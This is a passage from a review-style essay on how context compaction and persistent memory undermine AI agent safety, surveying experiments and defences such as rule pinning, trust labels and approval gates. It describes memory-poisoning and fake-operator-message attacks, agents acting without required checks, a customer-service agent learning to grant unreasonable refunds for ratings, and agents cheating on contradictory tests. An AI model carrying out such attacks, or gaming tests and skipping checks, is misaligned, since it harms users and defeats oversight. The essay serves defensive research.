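Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined longer runs with the coding harness OpenCode. Agents had up to six hours to rebuild an existing program, and the rules barred them from copying the original, wrapping it in new code or using the internet. The instructions for summarising called for "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

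Even so, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules and never omitted all three, while those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and those by the older GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. For models with the largest context windows, Salle and colleagues triggered compaction earlier than a harness normally would, so an ordinary run of the same length would have fewer summaries.

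The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in view, so there is no evidence here that losing the rules led to cheating. Cheating may even have caused the rules to be lost, because a model that is already breaking a rule has little reason to put it in the summary.

Salle and colleagues also analysed 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about features to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature request from the code it has already written, but the code is unlikely to contain an instruction such as "don't touch the login page".

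Wang and colleagues report a much lower average, with summaries preserving only 17% of the rules inserted into long histories. Most of their summarisers were fairly small open models, and the user stated the rule only once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of text. Some histories also combined separate conversations. The 81% figure is probably a better guide to coding sessions with a capable model, but it still means that almost one instruction in five was lost in a single compaction.

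Wang and colleagues found that summaries were more likely to preserve a rule if the user called it important, repeated it or stated it later in the session, though none of these measures made preservation reliable. With one combination of model and instructions, summaries of tool-use histories kept 36% of the rules stated at the start and 80% of those stated just before compaction.

### When a missing rule leads to harm

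Santos-Grueiro's results contrast with Chen's. In 90 runs with five models, the agents had access to an unsafe tool and received a neutral request, such as to resolve a support ticket. No agent tried to take an unsafe action. However, the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of the 90 runs. If agents acted unsafely in one in ten such runs, a set of 20 would still include no unsafe action about 12% of the time. The tool descriptions also contained hints about the policy in every run.

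The difference in the requests probably matters more. Chen's users asked outright for the forbidden action, so only the rule could stop the agents. Santos-Grueiro's users asked for something that an agent could do safely, and the agents had no particular reason to do it unsafely. Losing a rule is most dangerous when something later pushes the agent towards what the rule prohibited. The stored note about sharing results pushed the office assistant in this way.

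### Keeping rules outside the summary

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning, in which the harness stores the rules separately, inserts them word for word after every compaction and checks that they are still in effect. The pinned text was about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. With pinning, violations fell to 0% in all seven models. The agents did not become overcautious, and they completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the rule appeared only in the full history.

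Other experiments support storing rules separately. Among the compaction methods that Chen compared, one that always kept the oldest turn led to no violations, because that turn contained the rule. Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded agent histories while simulating a growing shortage of context space. A rule in the protected system prompt was never lost. When the rule was in the ordinary history, one version of the OpenHands software kept it until the space ran out and then lost it every time. The original recordings had filled at most 11% of the available space, so the replay shows what happens when space runs short but not how often real agents run short of it.

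Pinned rules can take up too much room. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends that the harness check whether all the applicable rules fit before it calls the model, and stop if they don't. In 48 test cases, a harness without this check went ahead with incomplete rules 25 times, and with the check it stopped in all 25 of those cases.

Pinning also works only for rules that the harness can extract as explicit statements, and people often mention rules in passing. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting rule to a register, which the harness attached to every summary. The register captured 90% to 95% of the inserted rules. It did worst on rules about what the agent may do, missing about 12% of them. On questions with two possible answers, the register raised compliance from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%. The small model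 read only what users wrote, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent had opened.

The main weakness of pinning is that the rule is still text, and other text can contradict it. Chen added a fake message from the operator, the company running the agent, to the recent history, stating that a new policy replaced the pinned rules. The agents then violated the pinned rule in 17% of 60 runs. When Chen labelled the rule as one that no conversation or tool output could override, the rate was still 10%. Because a genuine policy change would also reach the model as text, Chen concludes that operators need a separate, trusted channel for changing the rules, which text the agent reads cannot imitate.

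## How stored memories come to vouch for later requests

A note in persistent memory can give an agent a reason to go ahead, whereas compaction can remove a reason to hold back by deleting a rule. The office assistant's note, "User likes sharing results with the agency", doesn't authorise anything, but on day 20 it helps the assistant decide whom the manager means by "everyone".

### How a note loses its source

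*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, use, sharing with other agents or users, and deletion. During storage, the software may merge related notes to save room. The table follows the version of the example in which the note comes from an employee of the marketing agency.

| Stage | What the text says | What has changed |
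|---|---|---|
| Email, day 9 | "Your manager likes us to see the results." | Nothing yet. The sender's address is visible. |
| Writing, day 9 | "User likes sharing results with the agency." | The agency's claim about the manager now reads as the manager's own preference. |
| Merging, day 12 | "User likes sharing results with the agency and has approved emailing them." | A real approval, given for a chart of totals, now supports the agency's claim. |
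| Retrieval, day 20 | The same note, under the heading "User preferences" | The harness found it because the new request also mentions results. |
| Use, day 20 | The agency's address, in the list of recipients | The agency has helped to decide what the manager meant. |

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. In one example, a web page contains the words "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup", and the memory stored from it begins "user workflow memory". They had six open models write memories from outside material, using a prompt that asked for helpful notes but not for sources. In cases based on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, 96% to 100% of the memories presented outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. The harmful action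 followed less often. It occurred in 49% of these cases when Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories and there was no defence.

Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two commercial memory products a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Both stored it as a plain fact about Alice's access rights in all ten test cases, while a system that kept the original wording never did. Kwon then gave five models the same false claim in different wordings and asked them to decide on access requests. Every model granted 81% of the requests when the claim was stated flatly, even if it falsely cited an official record. The models granted between 0% and 40% when the claim said that Alice was "probably" an administrator.

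This can happen without an attacker. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an administrator but lost the role in a session that the memory system never saw. Both products kept the old fact, and the agent granted about 70% of the requests. When the correction came up in the same session, both products updated the memory and the agent granted none. The tests were small, and the agent had no other information about Alice. Three models that could also look her up in a reliable directory did not wrongly grant any requests.

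Merging makes it harder to trace a note to its source, because one sentence can contribute to many notes. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records everything the model could see when it wrote each memory. Deleting 1% of a conversation's turns also removed 73% of the memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. The larger figure overstates the influence of the deleted turns, since a model doesn't use everything it sees. But without such a record, nobody could tell which of those memories were affected.

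Repeated merging can damage even memories that were correct at first. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could always solve without memory. Its accuracy collapsed as it kept merging its notes on them, even though it had the correct solutions at every update.

### Harmful questions, with and without memories

A memory can be true, correctly attributed and harmless in itself, and still lead to harm. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced a test of this, PS-Bench, in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. They gave five memory systems the conversation histories of ten invented users, covering topics such as hobbies, work and plans. They then asked harmful questions in eight categories, including self-harm and financial crime, both without memories and with three retrieved memories per question. The table shows the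 share of questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Without memory | With memory, across the five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. Guo and colleagues give the increases in relative terms, from 15.8% to 243.7%, which makes them sound larger than they are. The smallest is about 4 percentage points and the largest about 22. Even with memory, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than a third of the questions.

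Guo and colleagues call the cause intent legitimation. Harmless personal information leads the model to infer an innocent purpose behind a harmful request, so it answers when it should refuse. In their example, the agent retrieves a memory about hiking, mistakes a malicious request for a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

To test this explanation, the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, to some users' histories and left the questions unchanged. GPT-4o then gave more harmful answers mainly in the categories related to the added theme, while the rate in other categories stayed level or fell. This is good evidence that the content of the memories matters, since extra text alone should have affected every category.

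However, the theme need not closely match the question. In the main experiment, GPT-4o's rate rose in all eight categories, although the histories were about everyday life. One reason may be that a memory system retrieves whatever is most similar to the question, so even an ordinary history can supply something that seems to fit.

Guo and colleagues also tried a remedy: the agent looks for memories that might make the request seem justified, then adds a reminder not to use them that way. With two of the memory systems, this cut GPT-4o mini's rate from about 29% to under 20%. They take the improvement as further support for their explanation. But the new rate is below the model's 23.1% without memory, so the reminder must also have made the model more cautious generally.

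PS-Bench has other limits. The models it tested are now old, its users are partly synthetic, and each test is one question and one text answer. An agent that can act has more ways to misuse a memory, and several later experiments examined them.

### One-off permissions that become standing rules

In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, it received a high-stakes task, such as changing where a payment goes, where asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem.

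Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the required check in fewer than 1% of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding chores, but they had about as much effect on everyday tasks.

A model that compared 599 of the notes with what the users had said rated 93% of them as broader. Liang and colleagues show why this matters with a simple model. Suppose that acting without asking is right in one context, c₀, and harmful in every other. A full note records both the action and the context, while a shortened one records only the action. An agent that follows the full note exactly never causes harm. An agent that follows the shortened note acts without asking everywhere, so its rate of harmful actions is

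P(x ≠ c₀)

where x is the context of the next task. If one task in ten is a routine clean-up, the shortened note leads to harm in the other nine.

Better notes would solve only part of the problem, because an agent can also overgeneralise when it reads a memory. When Liang and colleagues gave the two models the original transcript, with its context intact, instead of a note, the models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs. A note's breadth also did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so a reviewer could not reliably pick out the dangerous notes. However, the harness loaded the memory into every session, and a system that retrieved only relevant notes might have left some out.

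Even a memory that grants no permission can affect an agent's actions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's private habits, then asked for professional work. In one case the user liked to skim novels, and the agent chose a "quick" check over a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue. Across 105 scenarios, such memories changed 38% to 83% of the important settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. These are worst cases, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly revised each scenario to maximize the effect. When they swapped memories between scenarios so that the wording no longer overlapped, the effect shrank to 41% of its original size in GPT-5.4 and 85% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

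The experiments seem to conflict on whether memories should be detailed. Guo and colleagues found that systems storing detailed episodes tended to weaken safety more, while Liang and colleagues found that short notes were usually worse than full transcripts. Both findings could be right, because details of a user's life can suggest an innocent reason for a harmful question, while details of a permission make its limits clear.

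### Memories planted by an attacker

An attacker can exploit these weaknesses by choosing what the agent remembers. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted PS-Bench so that a malicious user first mentions an invented role or project, then asks a harmful question that fits it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 gave no harmful answers without memory, but with memory Claude gave them in 17.5% to 22.0% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 11.2% to 14.0%, depending on the memory system. Newer models are still susceptible to intent legitimation, at least when someone designs the memories for that purpose.

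Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested two-phase attacks on a working installation of OpenClaw connected to a real email account, a payment service and the computer's files. First, a message led the agent to save something false but plausible, such as an invented business habit. In a later session, a request prompted a harmful action that the saved material made look routine. The 12 scenarios included financial loss, leaks of private data and destroyed files. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the action without asking for confirmation.

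| What the attacker planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| False memories | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| False identity or rules | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Malicious skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Malicious skills are partly a different problem, because a skill can contain code that runs without the model reading it. False memories work by influencing the model's judgement, and the agents agreed to store between 87.5% and 100% of them, depending on the model.

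Wang and colleagues then told the agents to be careful about changing their own files and to wait for the owner's approval. The agents saved an average of 5% of the malicious updates to their memory and identity files, down from 87%, but they also saved only about 6% of the harmless ones, down from 100%. Some of the harmless updates were presumably waiting for approval, but the instruction made the agents reluctant to save anything and did little to help them tell a false memory from a true one.

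These success rates may be higher than an attacker would achieve on other systems. OpenClaw loads its memory files at the start of every session, so the planted material always reaches the model. In other systems, the agent has to retrieve the planted note first. Lin and colleagues cite the InjecMEM attack, which succeeded 76.6% of the time when the agent retrieved the planted memory but only 35.6% of the time overall. They warn against treating a success rate measured only after retrieval as the success rate of the whole attack.

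The survey also explains why checks on single sessions miss these attacks. The attacker may finish planting the memory weeks before the harmful action, so a check on either session covers only half of the attack. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) similarly describes how an attack on a single run becomes a long-term failure of provenance once outside text enters memory. An attacker can also divide the material across several tasks. In *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), every task the attacker submits and every lesson the agent stores must be harmless by itself, and only the combination makes the agent less safe. Checking each note as the agent writes it would not prevent this kind of cumulative failure within the memory.

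### Agents that learn from their own successes

Many agents also store lessons from finished tasks and reuse them. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how systems that keep whichever lessons led to success also keep unsafe shortcuts that worked, because the measure of success doesn't include safety. The agent then acts on those lessons, and its later behaviour makes them look normal.

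In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent that its memories were only for reference reduced the attack success rate to 13.1%.

They also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved steadily at first, then became much less safe at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This single simulation, with ten test questions at each checkpoint, shows how one success can become a general policy, but not how common such sudden changes are.

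A longer prompt might weaken a model's safeguards regardless of what it contains. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* tests this by replacing the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives attack success rates on a set of harmful web tasks.

| Model | Before learning | With experience from harmless tasks | With extra instructions of equal length |
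|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

The content of the experience therefore accounts for nearly all of the increase. Most of that content describes how to get things done, and little of it describes when to stop. But some of the increase reflects Claude becoming more competent. In 39% of the cases in which Claude became unsafe on a separate set of household tasks, the main reason was that the stored examples taught it the correct output format. Before that, it had failed at these harmful tasks for technical reasons.

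Newer models differ in how much stored memories affect them. Liang and colleagues had agents repair outdated software tests over ten sessions and keep notes on how to do it. In those sessions, changing the test was the right solution. They then gave the agents tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of these tasks without notes and 74% with them. The notes barely changed how often Claude Fable 5 cheated.

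Users can unknowingly reinforce a memory too. Lin and colleagues describe simulations by Kaneko and colleagues in which agents mentioned or assumed personal details from a stored profile, and users' replies then strengthened that profile. The office assistant might prompt such a reply by asking whether to include the agency "as usual". If the manager says yes without thinking, the next note records that the manager confirmed something the agency made up.

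Deleting the original memory may not undo the damage. In an experiment by Shang and colleagues, also described in the survey, an agent built new skills from the results of old ones. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

### When memory makes an agent safer

Memory can also supply context an agent needs to act safely. If the office assistant had stored the manager's rule about customer data, it might not have sent the appendix. A few experiments have measured such benefits.

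Wang and colleagues added facts to Claude Sonnet 4.5's memory, for example that refunds are irreversible. This cut the rate of harmful actions from 26.7% to 8.3% when no false memories had been planted, and from 89.2% to 35.8% when they had. *Membrane* (2026) describes a separate guard model that stores past attacks. Letting the guard keep learning from persuasion attacks as they arrived raised its detection score, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms, by 13.4 points on one test and 32.2 on another. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a guard that uses a user's profile and history to assess risk, on the grounds that the same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another.

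Agents can also overgeneralise from memories that encourage caution. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* reports that storing examples of refusals limited the rise in harmful actions, but also made agents refuse more harmless tasks. Liang and colleagues found something similar when users asked for tougher feedback after a setback. Five models wrongly found flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments without the resulting notes, but four of the five did so in 46% to 65% when they had the notes.

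So the objection is right that memory can make an agent safer, but the benefits came mostly from memories that someone had chosen for safety, or from a guard that only detected attacks. An ordinary assistant mainly stores preferences and procedures that worked, and in these experiments such memories usually made agents less careful. None of the experiments followed an agent that stored both kinds of memory over a long deployment, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

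## Giving memories a trust level, and what it costs

A trust label records a memory's source, which tends to get lost when the memory is rewritten. The harness attaches the label when the agent writes the note, based on the channel the information came through. In the simplest scheme, anything the user typed is trusted, and anything the agent wrote after reading an email, web page or shared file is untrusted. The harness has to assign the label itself because models often rewrite outside text as if it were the user's own history.

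Labels need two further rules to have any effect. First, a merged note takes the lowest trust level of its parts, so combining an outsider's claim with something the user said can't make the claim trusted. Second, a gate outside the model checks the memories behind each consequential action, such as moving money or sending data. If the action depends on an untrusted memory, the gate blocks it or asks the user first.

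Both rules would have applied in the version of the office assistant's run where the agency planted the note. The merged note of day 12 would have stayed untrusted, even though it included the manager's real approval. On day 20, the assistant would have had to ask before using that note to choose recipients.

### A new bank account arrives by email

Suppose the office assistant also pays suppliers, and one of them emails the number of its new bank account. Suppliers do change banks, but fraudsters send the same kind of email, and the text alone may not distinguish the two. A harness with trust labels might handle it like this:

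1. The assistant saves the number. The harness marks the note untrusted and records which email it came from.
2. The manager asks the assistant to add the supplier to a draft payment sheet. No money moves, so the assistant may use the number.
3. The manager asks it to pay the supplier's invoice. The payment depends on an untrusted note, so the harness shows the manager the number and its source and asks for confirmation.
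4. If the manager approves, the harness stores the number again as the manager's own statement, and later payments go through without a question.
5. If the manager instead recognises the email as a fraud, the harness can find and delete the notes that drew on it.

### Showing labels and enforcing them

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this design on six current models. In each run, a simulated back-office assistant worked through 60 sessions involving twenty invented companies. The user stated 20 details, such as a payout account or a billing contact. Another 15 true details and 30 planted items appeared only in outside documents. Ten of the planted items contradicted something the user had said, ten supplied a detail the user had never given, and ten were standing instructions to copy material to an outside address. Each model completed five runs, for a total of 150 planted items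 per model. An item succeeded if the agent later used its false value in a request that took effect, or carried out its instruction.

Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, memories had no labels. In the second, the harness labelled every memory and showed the labels to the model but enforced nothing. In the third, the harness also ran the gate, and a simulated user wrongly approved a planted value one time in ten.

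| Model | Planted items saved to memory | Succeeded, no defence | Succeeded, labels shown | Succeeded, labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, most of the difference between models arose when they read the documents and decided what to save. The five closed models were good at spotting commands. They saved something from only 34 of 290 documents with blunt wording such as "Ignore the earlier setting", but from 132 of 250 that stated the same kind of falsehood as fact. Caution at this stage also kept out true information, as GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight true payout accounts that arrived from outside.

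Visible labels were almost enough for four of the six models. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never took a consequential action when they had only an untrusted memory to go on (0 of 566 cases). Terra did so in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349. When a trusted and an untrusted memory were both available and the model used one of them, all six models chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. Llama and Terra evidently used the labels to rank memories, but didn't treat "untrusted" as a reason not to act.

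With the gate, the result was almost independent of the model. Llama's remaining 5% came entirely from false values that the simulated user approved, and the figure rose to 15% when that user approved half of them. A careless user made no difference for Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, because these models never proposed an untrusted value for approval. The gate improved their security by about one point at most. Motwani still argues for the gate because a company can't know in advance which kind of model it has, and an update can change the model from one kind to the other.

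The planted texts were fixed templates, and nobody adjusted them to get past the defence. The harness also looked up memories by exact topic, whereas real systems search by similarity, which gives an attacker more opportunities. The attack success rates without enforcement are therefore lower bounds. The gate's rules apply however an attack is worded, but a person has to give the confirmation, and the experiment involved no real people.

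### One question for each outside fact

Motwani measured how much trust levels hinder the agent by repeating the runs without any planted items. The table shows the share of requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% |
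| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Enforcement lowered the models' scores by 3 to 14 points. Every model ended at 86% because each of the 15 true outside facts required one exchange with the user, the first time a consequential request depended on it. Those exchanges affected 15 of the 105 requests, or 14%. The harness then kept each fact as the user's own statement, so the user never had to supply it again. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent relies on, not on how many requests it handles. An assistant that pays the same ten suppliers every month would soon stop asking, while one that deals with new contacts every day would have to keep asking.

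Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku responded to the untrusted label by asking the user for the detail. Llama never asked, so the harness showed a confirmation prompt for about 10% of requests. A prompt is arguably less work for the user than an open question, because the user only has to check the proposed value. Untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions, and under enforcement between 1% and 7% of requests needed a detail that had expired or that the model had never saved.

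Labels hampered the careful models more without enforcement than with it, because of how notes were merged. When the user answered a question, the next merge combined the answer with untrusted notes on the same topic. The merged note took the lower trust label and the earlier expiry date, so the model treated it as untrusted and asked again. For Sonnet, 55 of 130 exchanges concerned something the user had already supplied. The lowest-trust rule stops outside text from gaining authority, but it also lets outside text reduce the authority of the user's own words. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted notes with untrusted ones. Motwani cites a more extreme result from Zhan and colleagues, in which labelling merged memories by their least trusted source cut task success to about 5%.

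The labels did make it easier to clean up after an attack. When Motwani withdrew every document containing a planted item, 67% to 93% of the saved items survived in the undefended memories, because nothing connected them to their source. None survived in the labeled memories. She didn't measure how many true memories were lost too.

The tests left out the hardest version of the supplier's email, in which the manager has already told the assistant the supplier's old account number. The harness would rank that number above the emailed one, and the assistant would probably pay the old account without asking. In the tests, every true outside fact concerned a detail the user had never given, and no fact ever changed. The simulated user also always had the right answer. A real manager might look up the number in the same email that the harness gives low trust. If that email were fraudulent, the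 harness would then store the fraudster's account number as the manager's own statement.

### Tracing what each note came from

Motwani's harness treated everything the agent wrote after reading an outside document in a session as untrusted, whether or not the document had influenced it. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, trace influence more finely. Their system records which earlier entries, or parents, the model had in front of it when it wrote a note. It gives each parent a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for its influence, and a risk level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from outside). The note's own level is

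risk(note) = the highest risk(parent) among parents with *w* > τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator sets. Suppose τ is 0.3 and the assistant writes a note from the manager's remark and an email from the agency. If the email's weight is 0.6, the note gets level 3. If its weight is 0.2, the email doesn't count and the note is trusted.

The label can also disappear as the agent rewrites its own notes. In one of Ouyang and Hou's test schedules, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewriting, giving 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the outside label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth. Giving every parent a weight of 1 prevents this, but then harmless notes also become untrusted. A note with no recorded parent also counts as trusted by default. A stricter setting prevents this, but it also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had stored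 directly.

The gate in this system checks each part of an action separately, so a payment based on a trusted bill can go ahead even if the agent has also read an untrusted note. If the recipient came from the note, the gate can replace it with the one on the bill. In 13 scripted actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a gate that refused whenever outside text was present completed none. The gate that checks each part completed 9 and blocked the attacker's value in all 13. But if the supplier really had changed banks, replacing the recipient could restore the old account number.

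The success rate of three scripted attacks fell to zero, but the agent in those tests was also a script. The tests confirm that the rules work as designed, but they are weak evidence of how a model or a determined attacker would behave. In a small live test, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the model

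*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and prevents the acting model from reading untrusted memories. A second model, which has no tools, searches those memories, and the acting model receives only a handle, a reference whose content it can't see. To pay the supplier, the assistant would put the handle where the account number belongs. The harness would then show the user or another language model the exact number, its source and the manager's original request, and make the payment only if that reviewer accepted it.

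This arrangement is simple enough to support two theorems, which Jiang and colleagues verified with the proof checker Lean. According to the first, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed, or one that the gate approved, character for character, for that tool. The second compares two runs with the same user inputs and starting conditions but different untrusted memories. Let D be everything the harness displays to the user, together with the decisions made at the gate, and let B be the acting model's behaviour:

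D(run 1) = D(run 2) ⇒ B(run 1) = B(run 2)

In other words, a hidden memory can't change what the agent does unless something the user can see also changes. The theorems don't cover mistakes at the gate, and they assume correct labels, faithful displays and software that implements the rules correctly. Jiang and colleagues found an implementation error in a rival "provable" policy, which let through 2 of 20 attacks in each of two configurations. The tool that searched emails recorded the arrival of untrusted text in one place, while the check on outgoing email looked in another.

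PerMIT was tested on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants a memory that later leads the agent to send private data to the attacker. No attack succeeded when language models made the decisions at the gate. For some models this is weak evidence that PerMIT works, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 also resisted every attack without a defence. The result for Kimi-K2.5 is stronger evidence, because attacks on it had succeeded 80% of the time with two of the undefended memory designs.

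The models at the gate wrongly rejected between 3% and 34% of harmless requests. Kimi scored 50 for useful work with a small model at the gate, compared with 90 when the gate always decided correctly. Sharing approvals between users could reduce the work for people. In a simulated community of 120 users, it cut the approvals each user had to give by 38%. Sharing would help more with public facts than with one company's supplier accounts.

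### Ranking memories by trust

A memory system can also use trust labels to decide which memories the model sees. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this in his own company's product. He added three false memories for each of 120 benchmark questions about past conversations. The false memories made up about 1.2% of the total and contained no instructions. One gave the user's number of Spotify playlists as 15 instead of 20. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The product's content filter, which caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, rejected none of the 360 false memories. It could not have detected the false playlist count without the true one for comparison.

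The product ranked memories by a weighted sum, in which the two terms that matter here are

score = *w*ₛ × similarity to the question + *w*ₜ × trust

Memories from ordinary conversation had a trust value of 0.7, and those from outside material had 0. An outside memory therefore outranked one from conversation when its similarity score was higher by more than 0.7 × *w*ₜ/*w*ₛ. With the product's original weights (*w*ₜ = 0.15 for trust and *w*ₛ = 0.60 for similarity), that margin was 0.175. The false memories used the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32, so the trust ranking had no measurable effect.

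Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, for a margin of 0.544. Accuracy under attack improved to 47.5%. But when he removed the false memories and marked the true evidence as outside material, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. In a large memory, some trusted entry is almost always similar enough to outrank all outside material. The model usually responded that it didn't know the answer rather than inventing one.

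He concludes that no weight would both resist the attack and keep useful outside material. He tested only two weights, so a value in between might do somewhat better, though an attacker could also make the false memories more similar to the questions. He proposes instead a quota, which he has not built, to limit how much of the retrieved text can come from outside without excluding it altogether. For the supplier's email, a gate has a clear advantage over ranking, because the manager gets a question about the new account, whereas ranking may hide the email from the assistant.

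### What a label can't establish

Provenance shows where a memory came from, not whether it is true or what it permits. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in PerMIT does not mean "factual correctness". Confirming the supplier's account number requires evidence from outside the email, such as a call to a phone number the company already had. If the manager approves the account number without checking it, its label improves without any new evidence that it is correct.

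A trusted memory can also contribute to harm, as the office assistant's run shows. If the agency had planted the note about sharing results, a trust label would expose it. But in the original version the manager made the remark, so the note is trusted and true, and the gate would let it through. The note could still lead the assistant to include the agency on day 20, although the manager never said the agency could have customer records.

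Trust labels would also have missed the memories in PS-Bench that made harmful questions seem reasonable, because those memories came from the user's own conversations and would have counted as trusted. Guo and colleagues' reminder not to let memories justify a request did help. Across three memory systems, it reduced GPT-4o mini's harmful answers by an average of 27%. It helped least with A-Mem, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 24.1%, still slightly above the rate without memory.

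The reminder can also make the agent worse at answering questions about past conversations. On a separate test of this, A-Mem's score fell from 30 to 24, though two other memory systems scored about the same as before. And because the reminder is only text, a model could ignore it, as Llama ignored the labels.

A harness could add a firmer check by first judging the request without any memories, so that a remembered hobby or job couldn't make it seem acceptable. At best, this would return the rate of harmful answers to what it was without memory, and it would sometimes block requests that the user's circumstances make safe. For permissions, storing the limits along with the preference would help. If the memory had recorded that the manager wanted the agency to see "the regional totals", both the assistant and a gate could have checked the attachment on day 20 against that limit.

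## Approvals given once and never checked again

On day 10, the manager looked at an email with a chart of regional totals and chose "always allow" for the agency's address. The harness worked as its designers intended on both days, but because of that choice, on day 20 it let through an email with customer records attached, and the manager never saw it.

Complete mediation, a computer security principle from 1975, requires a system to check every access to every object. It also calls for caution in reusing the saved result of an earlier check, because the system has to update that result whenever someone's authority changes. A grant is a saved result. The harness consulted the manager's grant on day 20, but this established only that the manager had once approved an email to that address. No person or program considered whether this particular email should be sent.

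The manager's grant also left a gap of ten days between time of check and time of use. In the classic case of this weakness, a program checks that a file is safe to open, and someone swaps the file before the program opens it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested agents for it with 66 user tasks in which something the agent has inspected, such as a file, can change before the agent acts on it. Three defences together reduced the share of executed runs that were vulnerable from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

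### What coding agents remember about an approval

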